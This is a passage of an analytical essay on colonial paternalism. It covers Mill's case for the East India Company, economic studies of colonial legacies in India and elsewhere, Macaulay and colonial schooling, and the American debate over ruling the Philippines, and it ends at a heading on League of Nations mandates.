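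The acquittal settles little about how Hastings governed, but the trial is good evidence of how hard it was to hold the Company's officials to account. Parliament took a decade to reach a verdict on events in India, and a conviction could not have helped the people of Benares. A stronger point in the Company's favour is that its officials became more honest. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, raised their pay and stopped their private trade, but he also shut Indians out of the higher posts.

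### Mill's defence of the Company

By the 1850s the Company had changed. It no longer traded, its shareholders drew a fixed dividend, and trained officials ran its administration. When the government decided to abolish it after the uprising of 1857, Mill drafted the Company's petition to Parliament. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Thomas Baring presented the petition to the Commons on 9 February 1858.

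The petitioners argued that it was odd to punish the Company for any failure by giving all the power to ministers, who had held the deciding voice over India for decades. If a minister was to govern India, they said, he would need a council that drafted the despatches itself, and most of its members should not be his appointees. He should have to record his reasons whenever he overruled it. A council that could not check him would only shield him from blame. The petitioners also boasted that India had never cost the British treasury anything, which they could say because Indian taxpayers had paid for the government and its wars.

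A writer for The Victorian Web asks whether Mill believed all this or was trying to save his employer. He very probably believed it. Lal records in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos* that Mill refused a seat on the new council, and in 1861 he made the same case when the Company had nothing left to gain.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill began by conceding that a minister who answers to a people other than the one he governs is part of a despotism, not a free government. He thought that India could have only "a choice of despotisms", and that rule by the British public was among the worst.

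The British knew almost nothing about India and seldom thought about it. When they interfered, Mill expected them to be wrong. For example, Hindu parents would see the Bible lessons they demanded as a plot to convert their children. The British also listened to English settlers, who had friends and newspapers at home. Even when the public wanted justice for Indians, it heard from deposed princes and great landlords, not from "the silent myriads". A cabinet minister would think about English politics and would lose his post before he had learned the job.

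Mill wanted a permanent body of specialists to stand between India and the politicians. Its members would have "no duty to perform except to the governed", would gain little from misgovernment, and would make India their life's work. Ministers could inspect its work and veto its decisions but would not direct it. He thought the Company had stumbled on this arrangement, and that Parliament had destroyed it without understanding it.

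### Does the shield work?

Mill was right that an Englishman who voted for a bad Indian policy had little reason to learn whether it was bad, because he paid none of the tax and went through none of the famine. The twenty-nine peers in Westminster Hall support his point. Burke's remedy depended on steady attention from people who had no stake in the result, and they soon lost interest.

Mill's remedy has the same defect, however, because the specialists did not live with the results either. He held that responsibility to the governed is "the greatest of all securities for good government", yet his intermediate body was no more responsible to Indians than a cabinet minister was. He relied instead on removing its reasons to govern badly. But a shareholder with a fixed dividend has no reason to care whether India prospers, and an official with a secure post and a pension earns the same salary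 whether he is diligent or idle. Professional pride made up for this in some officials, but nobody outside the service could tell which ones.

The Company also failed to shield India from ministers. In 1838 Lord Auckland, the governor-general, invaded Afghanistan to forestall Russia, with the backing of the minister at the Board of Control. The minister could send his orders through a secret committee of directors, who had to pass them on without consulting their colleagues. The war ended in disaster, and Indian taxpayers paid most of the cost. Mill would have blamed the minister, but the constitution Mill was praising gave the minister this power. In 1852 Mill told a parliamentary committee that the authorities in London could undo very little of what the government in India had done, and he thought their most useful power was to comment on it afterwards.

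Lal sees Mill as an early source of the doctrine that the man on the spot knows best, which officials later used to excuse the violent repression of disturbances, as in the Punjab in 1919. Mill did want critics who understood the subject, and he valued parliamentary inquiry because it forced officials to explain themselves in public. But if only specialists can judge other specialists, hardly anyone can contradict them except the people they govern.

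Mill left those people out because he thought they were not ready to govern themselves. That does not justify leaving them out, since judging a government takes much less skill than running one. The farmers of Bengal in 1770 may have known nothing about public finance, but they knew long before the directors did that the Company's agents were taking their seed grain.

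## Did colonial rule improve the people it governed?

The East India Company's failures as a trustee do not settle whether British rule benefited Indians, so the premise that colonial rule benefits the people it governs needs separate evidence.

The effect of colonial rule is hard to measure because nobody observed India without it. Real agricultural income per acre there rose by about 35 per cent between 1870 and 1930, according to Donaldson's *Railroads of the Raj* (2018). Without the British, India might have industrialized like Japan, split into warring states or fallen to France. The same rise implies that British rule brought a large benefit if the alternative was war, but a large loss if it was industrialization. Countries that escaped conquest are not a clean comparison, because empires affected them too. Most economists have therefore compared colonies with one another, asking whether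 places with more colonial rule, or a different kind of it, did better.

### Direct and indirect rule in India

Indian princes kept about 45 per cent of the territory, with 23 per cent of the people. They ran their internal affairs while Britain controlled defence and foreign policy. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) compared their former states with the districts that Britain had governed directly. The British districts had more irrigation and higher crop yields after independence, but the British had annexed land with more rain and less barren ground, so their choice of territory could explain the advantage.

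Iyer avoided this problem by using a policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856. When a prince died without a natural heir, Dalhousie refused to recognize an adopted son and claimed the state. Governors before and after him usually accepted adopted heirs. Whether a prince died without a natural heir in those eight years should be unrelated to his state's later prospects, so the deaths work rather like a lottery. This happened in eight states, and Britain kept four of those states, which cover sixteen modern districts.

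The farming advantage disappears in this comparison, and the directly ruled districts do worse in other respects. In 1981 and 1991 they had 37 per cent fewer villages with a middle school, 46 per cent fewer with a good road and 70 per cent fewer with a basic health post. In the early 1990s their poverty rate was nearly 40 per cent higher and their infant mortality a third higher. Iyer also checked states whose princes died without heirs after 1858, when Britain no longer annexed such states, and found no similar effect on public services overall. The evidence comes from few states, and the combined result for public services is only just significant under a stricter test for small samples.

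Iyer's explanation is relevant to Mill's hope that professional officials would govern India better than princes or politicians. In 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had held their posts for less than a year, and those who did their jobs badly were usually punished with a transfer. A prince expected to rule for decades, but Britain could depose him for misrule, and between 1858 and 1947 it did so in 21 of the 71 states that Iyer studied. The states where it deposed a ruler did no better than the directly ruled districts. A defender of empire could give Britain some credit, since the threat that kept princes careful came from the British.

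Iyer says her comparison cannot show what India would have been like without colonial rule, because the princely states were part of the empire too. Her results count against the narrower claim that an Indian state gained from annexation, which Mill believed about Oudh.

Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, extended the figures and found that the gaps in schools, health centres and roads had closed by 2001. They credit Indian governments for deliberately building in places that lacked these things. The effects of the British land-tax systems lasted longer. Between 1988 and 2011, crop yields were still about 20 per cent higher in other areas than in those where officials had collected the tax through landlords, as in Bengal. However, that overall gap is no longer significant once Iyer and Weir correct for how the British chose each system.

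Researchers disagree about the effects of direct rule. Kundu and Vats (2021) estimate that investment is 8 to 10 per cent lower in areas formerly under direct British rule, but Iyer and Weir list studies that find more private investment there, less land inequality and a stronger position for women. The findings seem to depend a good deal on what researchers measure.

### Islands and settlers

The most favourable statistical evidence for colonial rule comes from small islands. In *Colonialism and Modern Income*, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006) collected data on 80 islands and found that each additional century as a colony was associated with about 41 per cent higher income per head in 2000. Because Europeans might have taken the best islands first, Feyrer and Sacerdote also used wind patterns, which made some islands easy for sailing ships to reach and others very hard, but have little direct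 effect on income now. The result was almost the same. The gain came entirely from years of colonial rule after 1700, which they connect with a more humane attitude among later colonizers.

Feyrer and Sacerdote's study compares long and short colonial rule, since only one of its 80 islands, Tonga, was never a colony. It also measures the income of the people who live on each island today, whoever their ancestors were. The Taíno population of Puerto Rico fell from an estimated 60,000 to 1,500 between 1505 and 1530, and by 1655 none of Jamaica's original inhabitants were left. Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge this and ask whether it is sensible to measure gains from a contact that wiped out the people contacted. Gains to the people who replaced them don't support the paternalist argument, which is that colonial rule benefits the people ruled.

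The data also had mistakes. Bertram (2007), in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, found that the Cook Islands, which supply ten of the 80 observations, were listed with 13 years of colonial rule, although New Zealand governed them from 1901 to 1965. Mayotte was listed with an income of $21,776 per head, when the usual estimates were between $2,000 and $4,000. Both kinds of error make long colonial rule look better than it was. Bertram also pointed out that islands still attached to a rich country get more aid and can send migrants there, so some of the apparent legacy of empire may come from these present-day ties. He did not dismiss the finding, because a separate set of larger countries gave a similar one. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007) defended the use of islands in a reply, and their published version of 2009 still reports a robust positive relationship between years of colonial rule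 and income. But Bertram also cites a study of British India in which districts that spent longer under British rule did worse.

In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson gave a different explanation, now the best-known account of colonial institutions. They argued that Europeans protected property and limited government in colonies where they could safely settle, but set up institutions for extracting wealth where disease killed settlers quickly, and that these institutions survived after independence. The three economists used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and priests to predict which kind of colony a place became, and found that former settler colonies are much richer today.

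Critics object that a deadly climate can also keep a country poor directly. The economist David Albouy showed that the death rates used for more than half the countries were taken from other countries. Even if the theory is right, it does little to support the paternalist argument. Settlers built the good institutions for themselves, usually on land taken from others. In most of Africa and India, where Europeans ruled large populations and claimed to do so for their benefit, the theory predicts bad institutions.

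A narrower study gives firmer evidence on the effects of extraction. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced villages in part of Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to the silver and mercury mines. Melissa Dell compared Peruvian households on either side of the old boundary and found consumption about a quarter lower inside it. Iyer and Weir report that a follow-up study found the gap just as large twenty years later.

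### Railways

The strongest case for a material benefit from British rule is India's railway network, which grew to 67,247 kilometres by 1930. Bullocks had carried most goods at no more than 30 kilometres a day, and trains could cover 600. Donaldson followed 235 districts from 1870 to 1930 and found that the arrival of a railway raised a district's real agricultural income by 16 per cent. About half of the gain came from cheaper trade. He also checked whether the British had simply sent railways to districts that were about to prosper, and found no gain in districts along more than 40,000 kilometres of surveyed but unbuilt line.

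This is good evidence that the railways helped, but Donaldson also notes that military motives usually decided where they went. The case therefore supports the benefit premise but not the trust premise, much as Marx expected. The study cannot show that India needed foreign rulers to get railways, though a divided India might have built fewer. Japan, under its own government, opened its first line in 1872 with British engineers and a loan raised in London.

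Higher average income may also help little in a bad year. Donaldson has said that this work leaves out year-to-year swings in income, which matter most in a famine. His separate work with Robin Burgess suggests that railways made failed rains less deadly. Millions of Indians still died in the famines of the late 1870s and late 1890s, when the main lines were already running.

### Macaulay's minute and the promise of mass education

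Almost everyone wants fewer infants to die, so rulers and ruled can agree on what counts as an improvement in health. Education was different because British officials hoped to use it to change what Indians valued.

In 1813 Parliament told the East India Company to set aside 100,000 rupees a year for literature and science in India. Officials later quarrelled over whether to spend the money on teaching in Sanskrit and Arabic or in English. Macaulay, who wanted English, settled the dispute with his *Minute* of 2 February 1835. He admitted that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, but thought one shelf of a good European library worth more than all the literature of India and Arabia. He also argued that a "comparatively ignorant" nation should not decide what its teachers taught.

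Macaulay also argued that Indians wanted to learn English. The government had to pay its 77 Arabic students in Calcutta a total of more than 500 rupees a month, while students of English paid fees. It had spent about 60,000 rupees in three years printing Arabic and Sanskrit books and sold less than 1,000 rupees' worth, while a society that sold English schoolbooks made a profit. Former students of the Sanskrit College had petitioned for jobs because nobody valued their learning.

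These figures are evidence of demand for English, but the British had helped to create that demand. Macaulay listed among the advantages of English that it was the language of the ruling class. A family that paid for English lessons may have admired English literature, or it may have wanted a government job for a son. If families had made the same choice under an Indian government that did business in Persian, it would have been far better evidence of what English was worth to Indians.

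Because the government could not afford to educate everyone, Macaulay proposed to form a class of interpreters between the British and the millions they governed. Its members would be Indian by descent but "English in tastes, in opinions, in morals and in intellect". They would then enrich the Indian languages until ordinary people could study European knowledge in them. The governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, agreed.

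Nineteen years later the Company promised much more. Sir Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, sent out *The Despatch of 1854 on General Education in India*, which laid the basis for universities, inspectors and grants to private schools. He wrote that the government had spent too much on a few students from the higher classes and had "too much neglected" the mass of the people, whom he wanted taught in their own languages. But he made grants conditional on pupils paying a fee, "however small". He also openly expected educated Indians to benefit Britain by supplying more raw materials and buying more British goods.

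The government never spent enough on education to keep its promise. In 1881 it spent 1.7 per cent of its budget on education and 21 per cent on railways, according to Chaudhary and Fenske. They report that in 1891 only 9.6 per cent of children of primary-school age were in school. By 1931 about 10 per cent of the population could read and write. Chaudhary (2007) shows in *An Economic History of Education in Colonial India* that primary schooling also lagged behind secondary schooling for most of the period from 1850 to 1917, so officials kept doing what Wood had told them to stop. The railways raised literacy mainly among men and in English, through secondary schools and primary schools for the elite.

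A defender can reply that mass literacy was low before the British came and that they were not the only obstacle. *Caste, Colonialism and Schooling* (2012) blames low public spending and the preference for secondary schools, but also India's many divisions of caste and religion. The reply is fair, but spending does seem to have raised literacy when officials tried it. In *Taxation and educational development*, Chaudhary (2010) estimates that 10 per cent more public spending per head in 1911 would have raised literacy among people aged 15 to 20 by 2.6 percentage points ten years later, though the effect was clear only for boys. In *Does history matter?*, Chaudhary and Garg (2014) find that colonial spending on primary schools still affected rural literacy in 1971, but not after that.

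### French and American schools

French policy went further than Macaulay's in principle. Under the doctrine of assimilation, colonial subjects could become French by adopting the language, laws and culture of France. Jules Ferry, who made primary schooling free and then compulsory in France in 1881–82, told the Chamber of Deputies in 1885 that "superior races" had a duty to civilize inferior ones. In practice, French West Africa had a small school system that taught in French and trained clerks, interpreters and teachers. By the late 1930s only about 80,000 of its roughly fifteen million people were French citizens, nearly all of them because they came from four old coastal towns in Senegal. Africans who learned French and adopted French habits usually remained subjects.

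The Americans came closest to providing the mass schooling that Wood had promised. After annexing the Philippines, the United States made English the language of instruction. In 1901 the army transport *Thomas* brought some five hundred teachers to Manila. School enrolment passed a million in the early 1920s, in a population of about eleven million. In 1939 roughly half of Filipinos over ten could read and write, compared with about a tenth of Indians in 1931.

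The gap makes it harder to believe that the British could have done no better, though it is not an exact measure of American generosity, since Spain had already ordered every Philippine town to open primary schools in 1863. American schooling also had failures. A survey commissioned by the colonial legislature reported in 1925 that most pupils left by the fourth grade, with too little English to be of much use to them.

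### Educating nationalists

The class of English-educated interpreters that Macaulay wanted did emerge, but many of its members turned against the government that had trained them. Lawyers, teachers and journalists with an English education dominated the Indian National Congress, founded in 1885. Dadabhai Naoroji, an early president of the Congress who had been a professor of mathematics at a college in Bombay, titled his book *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* because he judged the government by principles that Britain professed. English also gave Bengalis, Tamils and Marathis a common language in which to organize.

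Some officials complained that too much literary education had made Indians seditious. But in 1833 Macaulay had told the House of Commons that the day when Indians demanded European institutions would be the proudest in English history. On his view, and on Mill's, Indian nationalists were evidence that British rule had built the capacity for self-government.

The evidence that British rule improved Indians is weaker than it looks. English schools gave the nationalists some of their arguments, but Indians had run governments long before the schools opened, and the Indian National Congress spent decades asking for powers that the British refused. Indians did learn from the British, but they had to fight them for the right to use what they had learned, so the nationalists' success is poor evidence of British good intentions. The improvement also reached very few people. Official policy neglected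 primary schools, and a nationalist movement led by a tiny educated class is what such a policy would produce.

### Can later gratitude justify the rule?

Many people have valued what colonial schools gave them or left behind. Léopold Senghor, the first president of Senegal, wrote poetry in French celebrating African culture and became a member of the Académie française. The Indian writer Chandra Bhan Prasad celebrates Macaulay's birthday. Prasad is a Dalit, from the castes that others treated as untouchable, and he argues that English gave Dalits access to an education that upper castes had long denied them.

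In a 1972 essay, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a parent's control of a child as a wager that the child will later see that the control was wise. A defender of empire can make the same wager about a colonised people, arguing that its members object now but will approve once they have the benefits, and that their later judgement deserves more weight because they will know more.

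The trouble with relying on people's later approval is that their ruler can influence it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined two reasonable people with different religious beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Each would afterwards sincerely accept the new belief. Rawls thought that their acceptance would not justify imposing the process on them, since the process would produce the same approval whichever belief was true.

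Colonial officials wanted their subjects to approve of their rule. Wood wrote that British reforms would last only with "a general sympathy in the native mind", which education alone could secure. The literary scholar Gauri Viswanathan, in *Masks of Conquest* (1989), showed how English literature served this purpose. Because the government had promised to stay neutral in religion, it could not openly teach Christianity in its own schools, so it used Shakespeare, Milton and other authors to convey the moral lessons instead. English literature became an established subject in India before it did in England. Viswanathan argues that the cultivated and just Englishman whom pupils met in books hid the one who collected the taxes. The Filipino historian Renato Constantino similarly complained that American schools had taught Filipinos to see their conquerors as benefactors. Gandhi and the psychiatrist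 Frantz Fanon also attacked colonial education for making people despise their own society.

The defender's best answer is that ordinary schools shape their pupils too. Ferry's schools punished Breton children for speaking Breton and taught them to love France. No adult chose the values they use to judge their upbringing. If approval didn't count whenever a school had helped to form it, nobody could rightly be grateful for an education.

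This answer shows that shaping alone does not discredit approval. But Breton fathers could vote for the deputies who made the school laws, while Indian fathers had no such power over Macaulay. Their children were also still forming their values, whereas Rawls's example concerns adults who already have them. The comparison works best for Indian parents who chose to send their children to an English school. Their consent at the time justifies the schooling without any need for later gratitude. But the nine-tenths who never learned to read had not agreed to be conquered and taxed, and the gratitude of graduates cannot substitute for theirs.

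A critic who discounts the graduates' gratitude must also consider whether to discount their complaints, since Naoroji learned some of his standards in the same schools. The complaints are better evidence, though, because they arose in spite of the teaching. Officials wanted sympathy and would probably have obtained some whether their rule was good or bad.

Prasad's approval is harder to dismiss, because he was born after independence and is comparing English with the caste system, which he knows well. His testimony is good evidence that English greatly benefited some Indians, but it doesn't show that Indians needed to be conquered to learn it. In 1823, twelve years before Macaulay's minute, Rammohan Roy wrote to the governor-general objecting to a new Sanskrit college and asking for teachers of mathematics, chemistry and anatomy instead.

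## What did Americans argue about ruling the Philippines?

When American teachers reached Manila in 1901, a war was under way, and Americans had already been arguing for three years about whether to be there at all. The Declaration of Independence, the country's founding document, states that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed, so Americans who wanted to rule Filipinos for their own good had to explain why that principle did not apply to Filipinos.

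### From Manila Bay to the Organic Act

The United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in April 1898. Congress declared that the Cubans were by right free and independent, and President William McKinley had said that annexing Cuba by force would be "criminal aggression". Neither had mentioned the Philippines, a Spanish colony of about seven million people where a revolt had begun in 1896. On 1 May Commodore George Dewey destroyed the Spanish fleet in Manila Bay. An American ship brought the rebel leader Emilio Aguinaldo home from exile. His forces took most of the main island, Luzon, and he declared independence on 12 June. In August the Spanish garrison surrendered Manila to the Americans after a staged battle, and American troops kept the Filipinos out of the city.

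Spain sold the islands to the United States for $20 million in the Treaty of Paris, signed on 10 December. Eleven days later McKinley proclaimed that the Americans came as friends and their mission was "benevolent assimilation", as quoted in ReConnect/ReCollect's *Benevolent Assimilation*. General Elwell Otis, the commander in Manila, expected the text to provoke resistance, so he published a version without words such as "sovereignty". But another general had already released the original in the city of Iloilo and reported that people there laughed at it, according to *The Benevolent Assimilation Proclamation*.

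Meanwhile a Filipino congress at Malolos, north of Manila, had written a constitution that provided for religious freedom, free and compulsory primary schooling, and an assembly that could hold the president's ministers to account. The republic's government took office on 23 January 1899. Fighting between its army and the Americans broke out on 4 February, and two days later the Senate ratified the treaty by 57 votes to 27, one more than it needed. Senators then tied on a resolution by Augustus Bacon that promised the Filipinos independence on the same terms as Cuba, and the vice president broke the tie by voting against it.

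The Filipinos turned to guerrilla war late in 1899. Some American soldiers tortured prisoners with the "water cure", forcing water down their throats, and in Batangas province the army herded civilians into guarded zones. The usual estimates are that about 4,200 Americans, 20,000 Filipino soldiers and up to 200,000 Filipino civilians died, most of the civilians from hunger and disease. Nobody counted civilian deaths at the time, and historians disagree about how many of the 1902 cholera deaths to attribute to the war.

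On 1 July 1902 Congress passed the Philippine Organic Act. It kept an American governor and an appointed commission, promised an elected lower house, and granted most of the rights in the Bill of Rights, but not trial by jury. Three days later Theodore Roosevelt, now president, declared the war over, though fighting continued in places for years.

### The case for annexation

McKinley explained his decision to a group of Methodist churchmen in November 1899. In *Interview with President McKinley*, Rusling (1903) recalled him saying that returning the islands to Spain would be dishonourable, and that giving them to France or Germany, America's commercial rivals, would be "bad business". McKinley expected anarchy if the Filipinos were left to themselves, because he thought they were unfit for self-government. He concluded that the only option left was to take all the islands and "uplift and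 civilize and Christianize" their people, most of whom were already Catholic. History Matters warns that Rusling's own faith may have coloured the religious parts of this account, but finds that the arguments match McKinley's official correspondence.

McKinley argued for annexing the Philippines by rejecting the alternatives, but he left out the one his government had promised Cuba, which was independence with American protection. Rival powers were a real danger, since Germany bought most of Spain's remaining Pacific islands in 1899, but the United States could have kept Germany out of the Philippines without governing Filipinos.

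McKinley discussed consent in a speech in Boston on 16 February 1899, printed in *Speeches and Addresses of William McKinley*. He said that the Americans already had the Filipinos' consent "in every aspiration of their minds", that nobody could ask for it while Filipinos were shooting at their rescuers, and that a higher moral obligation made consent unnecessary. The third claim, if true, made the first two unnecessary to his argument. He also promised to help the Filipinos become self-governing, and predicted that their descendants would bless the American republic for ages.

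Albert Beveridge, a new senator from Indiana who had toured the islands, tried to reconcile annexation with the Declaration of Independence. In *U.S. Senator Albert J. Beveridge speaks on the Philippine Question* (1900), he argued that life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness were the ends of government, that consent was only one means to them, and that people who could not govern themselves needed other means. He called self-government the degree that crowns "the graduate of liberty" and said Anglo-Saxons had taken a thousand years to earn it. He added that Americans had never asked the Indians or the inhabitants of Louisiana for their consent, and asked how anyone could deny the Declaration to the Indian at home and grant it to the Malay abroad.

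This was a good debating point, because many of his opponents had accepted American policy towards the Indians. Carl Schurz, a German immigrant and one of the leading critics of annexation, had administered it as secretary of the interior from 1877 to 1881. But Schurz had already given the best answer. He admitted that Americans had never fully lived up to the principle of consent, and said they had a duty to move towards it, not away from it.

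As evidence that Filipinos were not ready to govern themselves, Beveridge reported that planters and traders had told him elections would go well because employers would make their workers vote as instructed. He proposed American governors in every province, with advisory councils that might grow into legislatures. Yet he also said that the islands were "ours forever" and a base for trade with China, so his plan would train Filipinos for self-government without setting a date for it. In his reply, printed in *Senate speeches on US rule in the Philippines*, Senator George Hoar of Massachusetts said he had listened in vain for the words right, justice, duty and freedom. Beveridge had mentioned duty several times, but spent much of the speech on commerce and sea power.

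Roosevelt combined the claim that Filipinos were unfit for self-government with an appeal to manliness. In his speech *The Strenuous Life* (April 1899), he said that many Filipinos showed no sign of becoming fit for it, though others might under firm supervision. He argued that the American victory would have done harm if anarchy replaced Spanish tyranny. He accused people who invoked the consent of the governed of trying to excuse their own timidity. Christianity Today's *Nation on Mission* (2008) likewise describes Roosevelt and Beveridge as young men who wanted the country to assert its vigour on the world stage. That motive gives no reason to think American rule would be good for Filipinos.

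### The case against annexation

Opponents founded the American Anti-Imperialist League, whose supporters included the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie and the philosopher William James. In the *Platform of the American Anti-Imperialist League* (1899), they called subjugating any people "criminal aggression", using McKinley's own phrase against him. They quoted Abraham Lincoln's statement that no man is good enough to govern another without his consent. They regretted the killing of Filipinos, but wrote that they "more deeply resent the betrayal of American institutions at home".

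Schurz explained how ruling others might damage those institutions. In *American Imperialism*, an address in Chicago a month before the war began, he said that annexation would create two classes of Americans, those who took part in government and those they ruled. He argued that a democracy that ruled like a king abroad would acquire habits of thought that would spread home, where the poor and powerless would be the first to suffer from them. It would also need a large army, which Americans had prided themselves on not needing.

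He also answered the claim that Filipinos were incapable of governing themselves. He said they might govern badly, with corruption and civil war, but Americans had also fought a civil war, tolerated lynching, and let the Tammany political machine run New York. He proposed that the interested powers guarantee the islands' neutrality, as they did Belgium's, and that the United States leave once a local government could keep order.

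William Jennings Bryan had persuaded some Democratic senators to ratify the treaty because he trusted Congress to free the islands afterwards. Congress did not, and he campaigned against annexation as the Democratic candidate for president in 1900. In *Against Imperialism*, he observed that every king promises good government, whereas the people of a republic secure for themselves what they believe to be good. He also argued that if capable peoples may seize incapable ones, government rests only on force. This is a strong objection to the permission premise because it holds even if the Filipinos were incapable. Bryan lost the election, but voters were also judging him on the currency and the economy, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about the Philippines.

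Bryan's argument for Philippine independence depended partly on race. He said that Filipinos could not be subjects, because "a republic can have no subjects", and could not be citizens, because they were so different from Americans in race and history that "amalgamation is impossible". Schurz called the islands' peoples "utterly alien" and was alarmed that they might elect senators. Without the racial claim, Bryan's argument would have allowed the United States to admit the islands as states with equal votes. Opponents could still have objected that the Filipinos had not consented to join, so the case against annexation did not need the racial claim. WGBH's *Anti-Imperialism* notes that opponents' motives ranged from a belief in self-government to racist concerns, and Bryan and Schurz each expressed both in a single speech.

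Mark Twain focused on the gap between what Americans professed and what they did. In *To the Person Sitting in Darkness* (1901), he wrote that there must be two Americas, one that sets the captive free and one that takes his new freedom away. Hoar, a Republican, opposed his own party until the end. He charged in the Senate in May 1902 that the government had killed uncounted thousands of the people it wanted to benefit.

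The argument that empire corrupts democracy at home gives Americans a reason to leave the Philippines whether or not Filipinos are better off under American rule. It does not refute the paternalist argument, since a guardian can be worse off for looking after a child who benefits. The Anti-Imperialist League could use it to win over voters who had no interest in Filipinos, but the League's platform gave more weight to the harm to Americans than to the deaths in Luzon.

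### The Filipino case

Aguinaldo protested on 5 January 1899, the day after Otis published his version of the proclamation. He pointed out that he had come back on an American warship to win independence, and that an American general's manifesto had promised the Filipinos liberty. In *Response of Emilio Aguinaldo*, he complained that Otis had broken every promise made to him. Dewey later told the Senate he had never promised independence. Even if Dewey was right, the Americans had used Aguinaldo's army against Spain knowing it was fighting for independence.

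In September 1899 an American magazine published *Aguinaldo's Case Against the United States*, by an anonymous representative of Aguinaldo. He answered the claim that Filipinos were incapable of governing themselves by arguing that people could have said the same of Japan fifty years earlier, and of the Americans when they rebelled against England. But he also complained that American newspapers had portrayed Filipinos as if they were Africans or Mohawk Indians. The introduction to *Excerpt from Aguinaldo's Case Against The United States* notes that this complaint accepts the racial hierarchy and claims a higher place in it for Filipinos.

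Apolinario Mabini, the Philippine republic's first prime minister, rejected American rule in any form. In a manifesto of April 1899, he warned that race hatred was crueller among Anglo-Saxons than among Spaniards, and he could point to the treatment of black Americans as evidence. Many anti-imperialists saw American racism as a reason to keep Filipinos out of the United States, but Mabini saw it as a reason to doubt the trust premise.

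Apolinario Mabini wrote at least twice to the commission McKinley had sent to the islands, asking for an armistice, according to Batangas History's *Apolinario Mabini's Letters to the Philippine Commission* (2019). In late April, Filipino envoys asked McKinley's general, Otis, for a truce so that their congress could meet and decide about peace. Otis refused because a truce would have recognized the republic. His refusal undermines McKinley's claim in Boston that nobody could ask for the Filipinos' consent until the shooting stopped.

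American troops captured Mabini in December 1899, and his appeal to the American people appeared in the *North American Review* the next month. In 1901 the army deported him to Guam for refusing to swear allegiance to the United States. There he wrote a history of the revolution that blamed its failure on Aguinaldo, who he thought had put his own power first. He also condemned the killing of the republic's ablest general, Antonio Luna, by Aguinaldo's soldiers. Mabini was criticizing a leader, not the Filipinos' ability to govern themselves, though a defender of annexation could cite his account as evidence that they lacked it. The republic had only twelve days between its inauguration and the war, which was too little time to show whether it could have governed well.

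### The Insular Cases

The Supreme Court had to decide whether people in the new territories had the same constitutional protections as other Americans. The main decision, *Downes v. Bidwell* (May 1901), concerned a merchant who had paid $659.35 in duty on oranges from Puerto Rico, which Spain had also given up. The Constitution requires duties to be uniform throughout the United States, so the tax was unlawful if Puerto Rico was part of the country. The Court held in another case that day that the island was no longer foreign, but in *Downes* it held by five votes to four that the island was not part of the United States for the purpose of this tax.

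Justice Edward White's opinion later became the accepted doctrine. He distinguished "incorporated" territories, which Congress had made part of the United States, from "unincorporated" ones, which only belonged to it. In unincorporated territories Congress had to respect only "fundamental" rights, and judges would decide which rights those were. In 1904 the Court held that trial by jury was not a fundamental right in the Philippines, and upheld the libel convictions of two Manila newspapermen whom a judge had tried without a jury.

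Justice Henry Brown gave a version of the incapacity premise in *Downes* when he wrote that governing "alien races" in the new possessions on Anglo-Saxon principles might for a time be impossible. He did not say how to tell when that time had passed. Chief Justice Melville Fuller warned in dissent that Congress could now leave a territory's status ambiguous indefinitely. Puerto Rico is still unincorporated, and its people, though American citizens since 1917, have no voting member of Congress.

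The decisions also made the trust premise harder to defend. Filipinos depended on a Congress in which they had no vote, and the Constitution limited Congress less in the Philippines than in the states. The Organic Act restrained Congress somewhat, for instance by capping the land a corporation could own, but a later Congress could change the act.

### Which predictions came true?

Both sides made predictions that later events could test.

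| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annexation would lead to war with the Filipinos | Schurz | It began a month later |
| Puerto Rico would soon be a state, and Americans would want everything down to a Central American canal | Schurz | Puerto Rico is not a state; the United States occupied several countries in the region but annexed little |
| Americans would not dare to educate Filipinos | Bryan | They built mass schooling |
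| The islands would be American forever | Beveridge | Congress promised independence in 1916, and it came in 1946 |
| The islands would open China's vast markets | Beveridge | China bought only a small share of American exports |
| Filipinos would become self-governing | McKinley | They elected an assembly in 1907 and became independent in 1946 |

In *Against American Imperialism*, an abridged version of Schurz's address, the editor credits him with predicting that the new territories would never get the full voice of states. Most of them never did, but in the address itself Schurz worried that Puerto Rico would get that voice too quickly.

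Bryan had argued that the United States dared not educate Filipinos, because they would read the Declaration of Independence and mock American inconsistency. The United States did open public schools, but he was right about their effect. Maximo Kalaw attended them and became an advocate of independence, although, according to the introduction to his book, the teachers tried to persuade pupils that the Philippines was destined to remain under American control.

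Nobody can know whether, without American rule, the islands would have fallen into anarchy or been taken by a rival. But American rule did not stop Japan from conquering them in 1941–42. Even Theodore Roosevelt, in a 1907 letter, called the Philippines "our heel of Achilles" because they made the United States vulnerable to Japan.

The prediction that empire would damage democracy at home is the hardest to judge. American democracy survived and in some ways expanded, as when women won the vote nationally in 1920. But Schurz had said that the least powerful would suffer first, and Southern states were taking the vote from black citizens in these years. The *Atlantic Monthly* asked why a stronger race that could impose its will across the globe should not do so in South Carolina and Mississippi. Empire gave these states an excuse, but it was not their original motive, since Mississippi had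 begun disfranchising black voters in 1890, before the United States took the Philippines.

Alfred McCoy's *Policing America's Empire* (2009) connects surveillance in the United States to colonial rule in the Philippines, where the Americans built an extensive surveillance system with files on thousands of Filipinos. Ralph Van Deman, an army officer, had worked on that system in Manila and learned his methods by governing people who had no constitutional right to object. In 1917 he founded the army's intelligence service in Washington, which spied on American radicals and critics of the First World War. The United States would probably have done some of this anyway, since European governments without this experience also spied on dissenters during the war.

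## When is a people ready to govern itself, and who decides?

In 1916 the American Congress promised to withdraw from the Philippines "as soon as a stable government can be established therein". The exit premise rests on such promises, which mean little unless someone can define readiness and say who will certify it. The League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War, made the most elaborate attempt to do so. In 1931 its officials had to decide whether Iraq could govern itself.

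### The mandates

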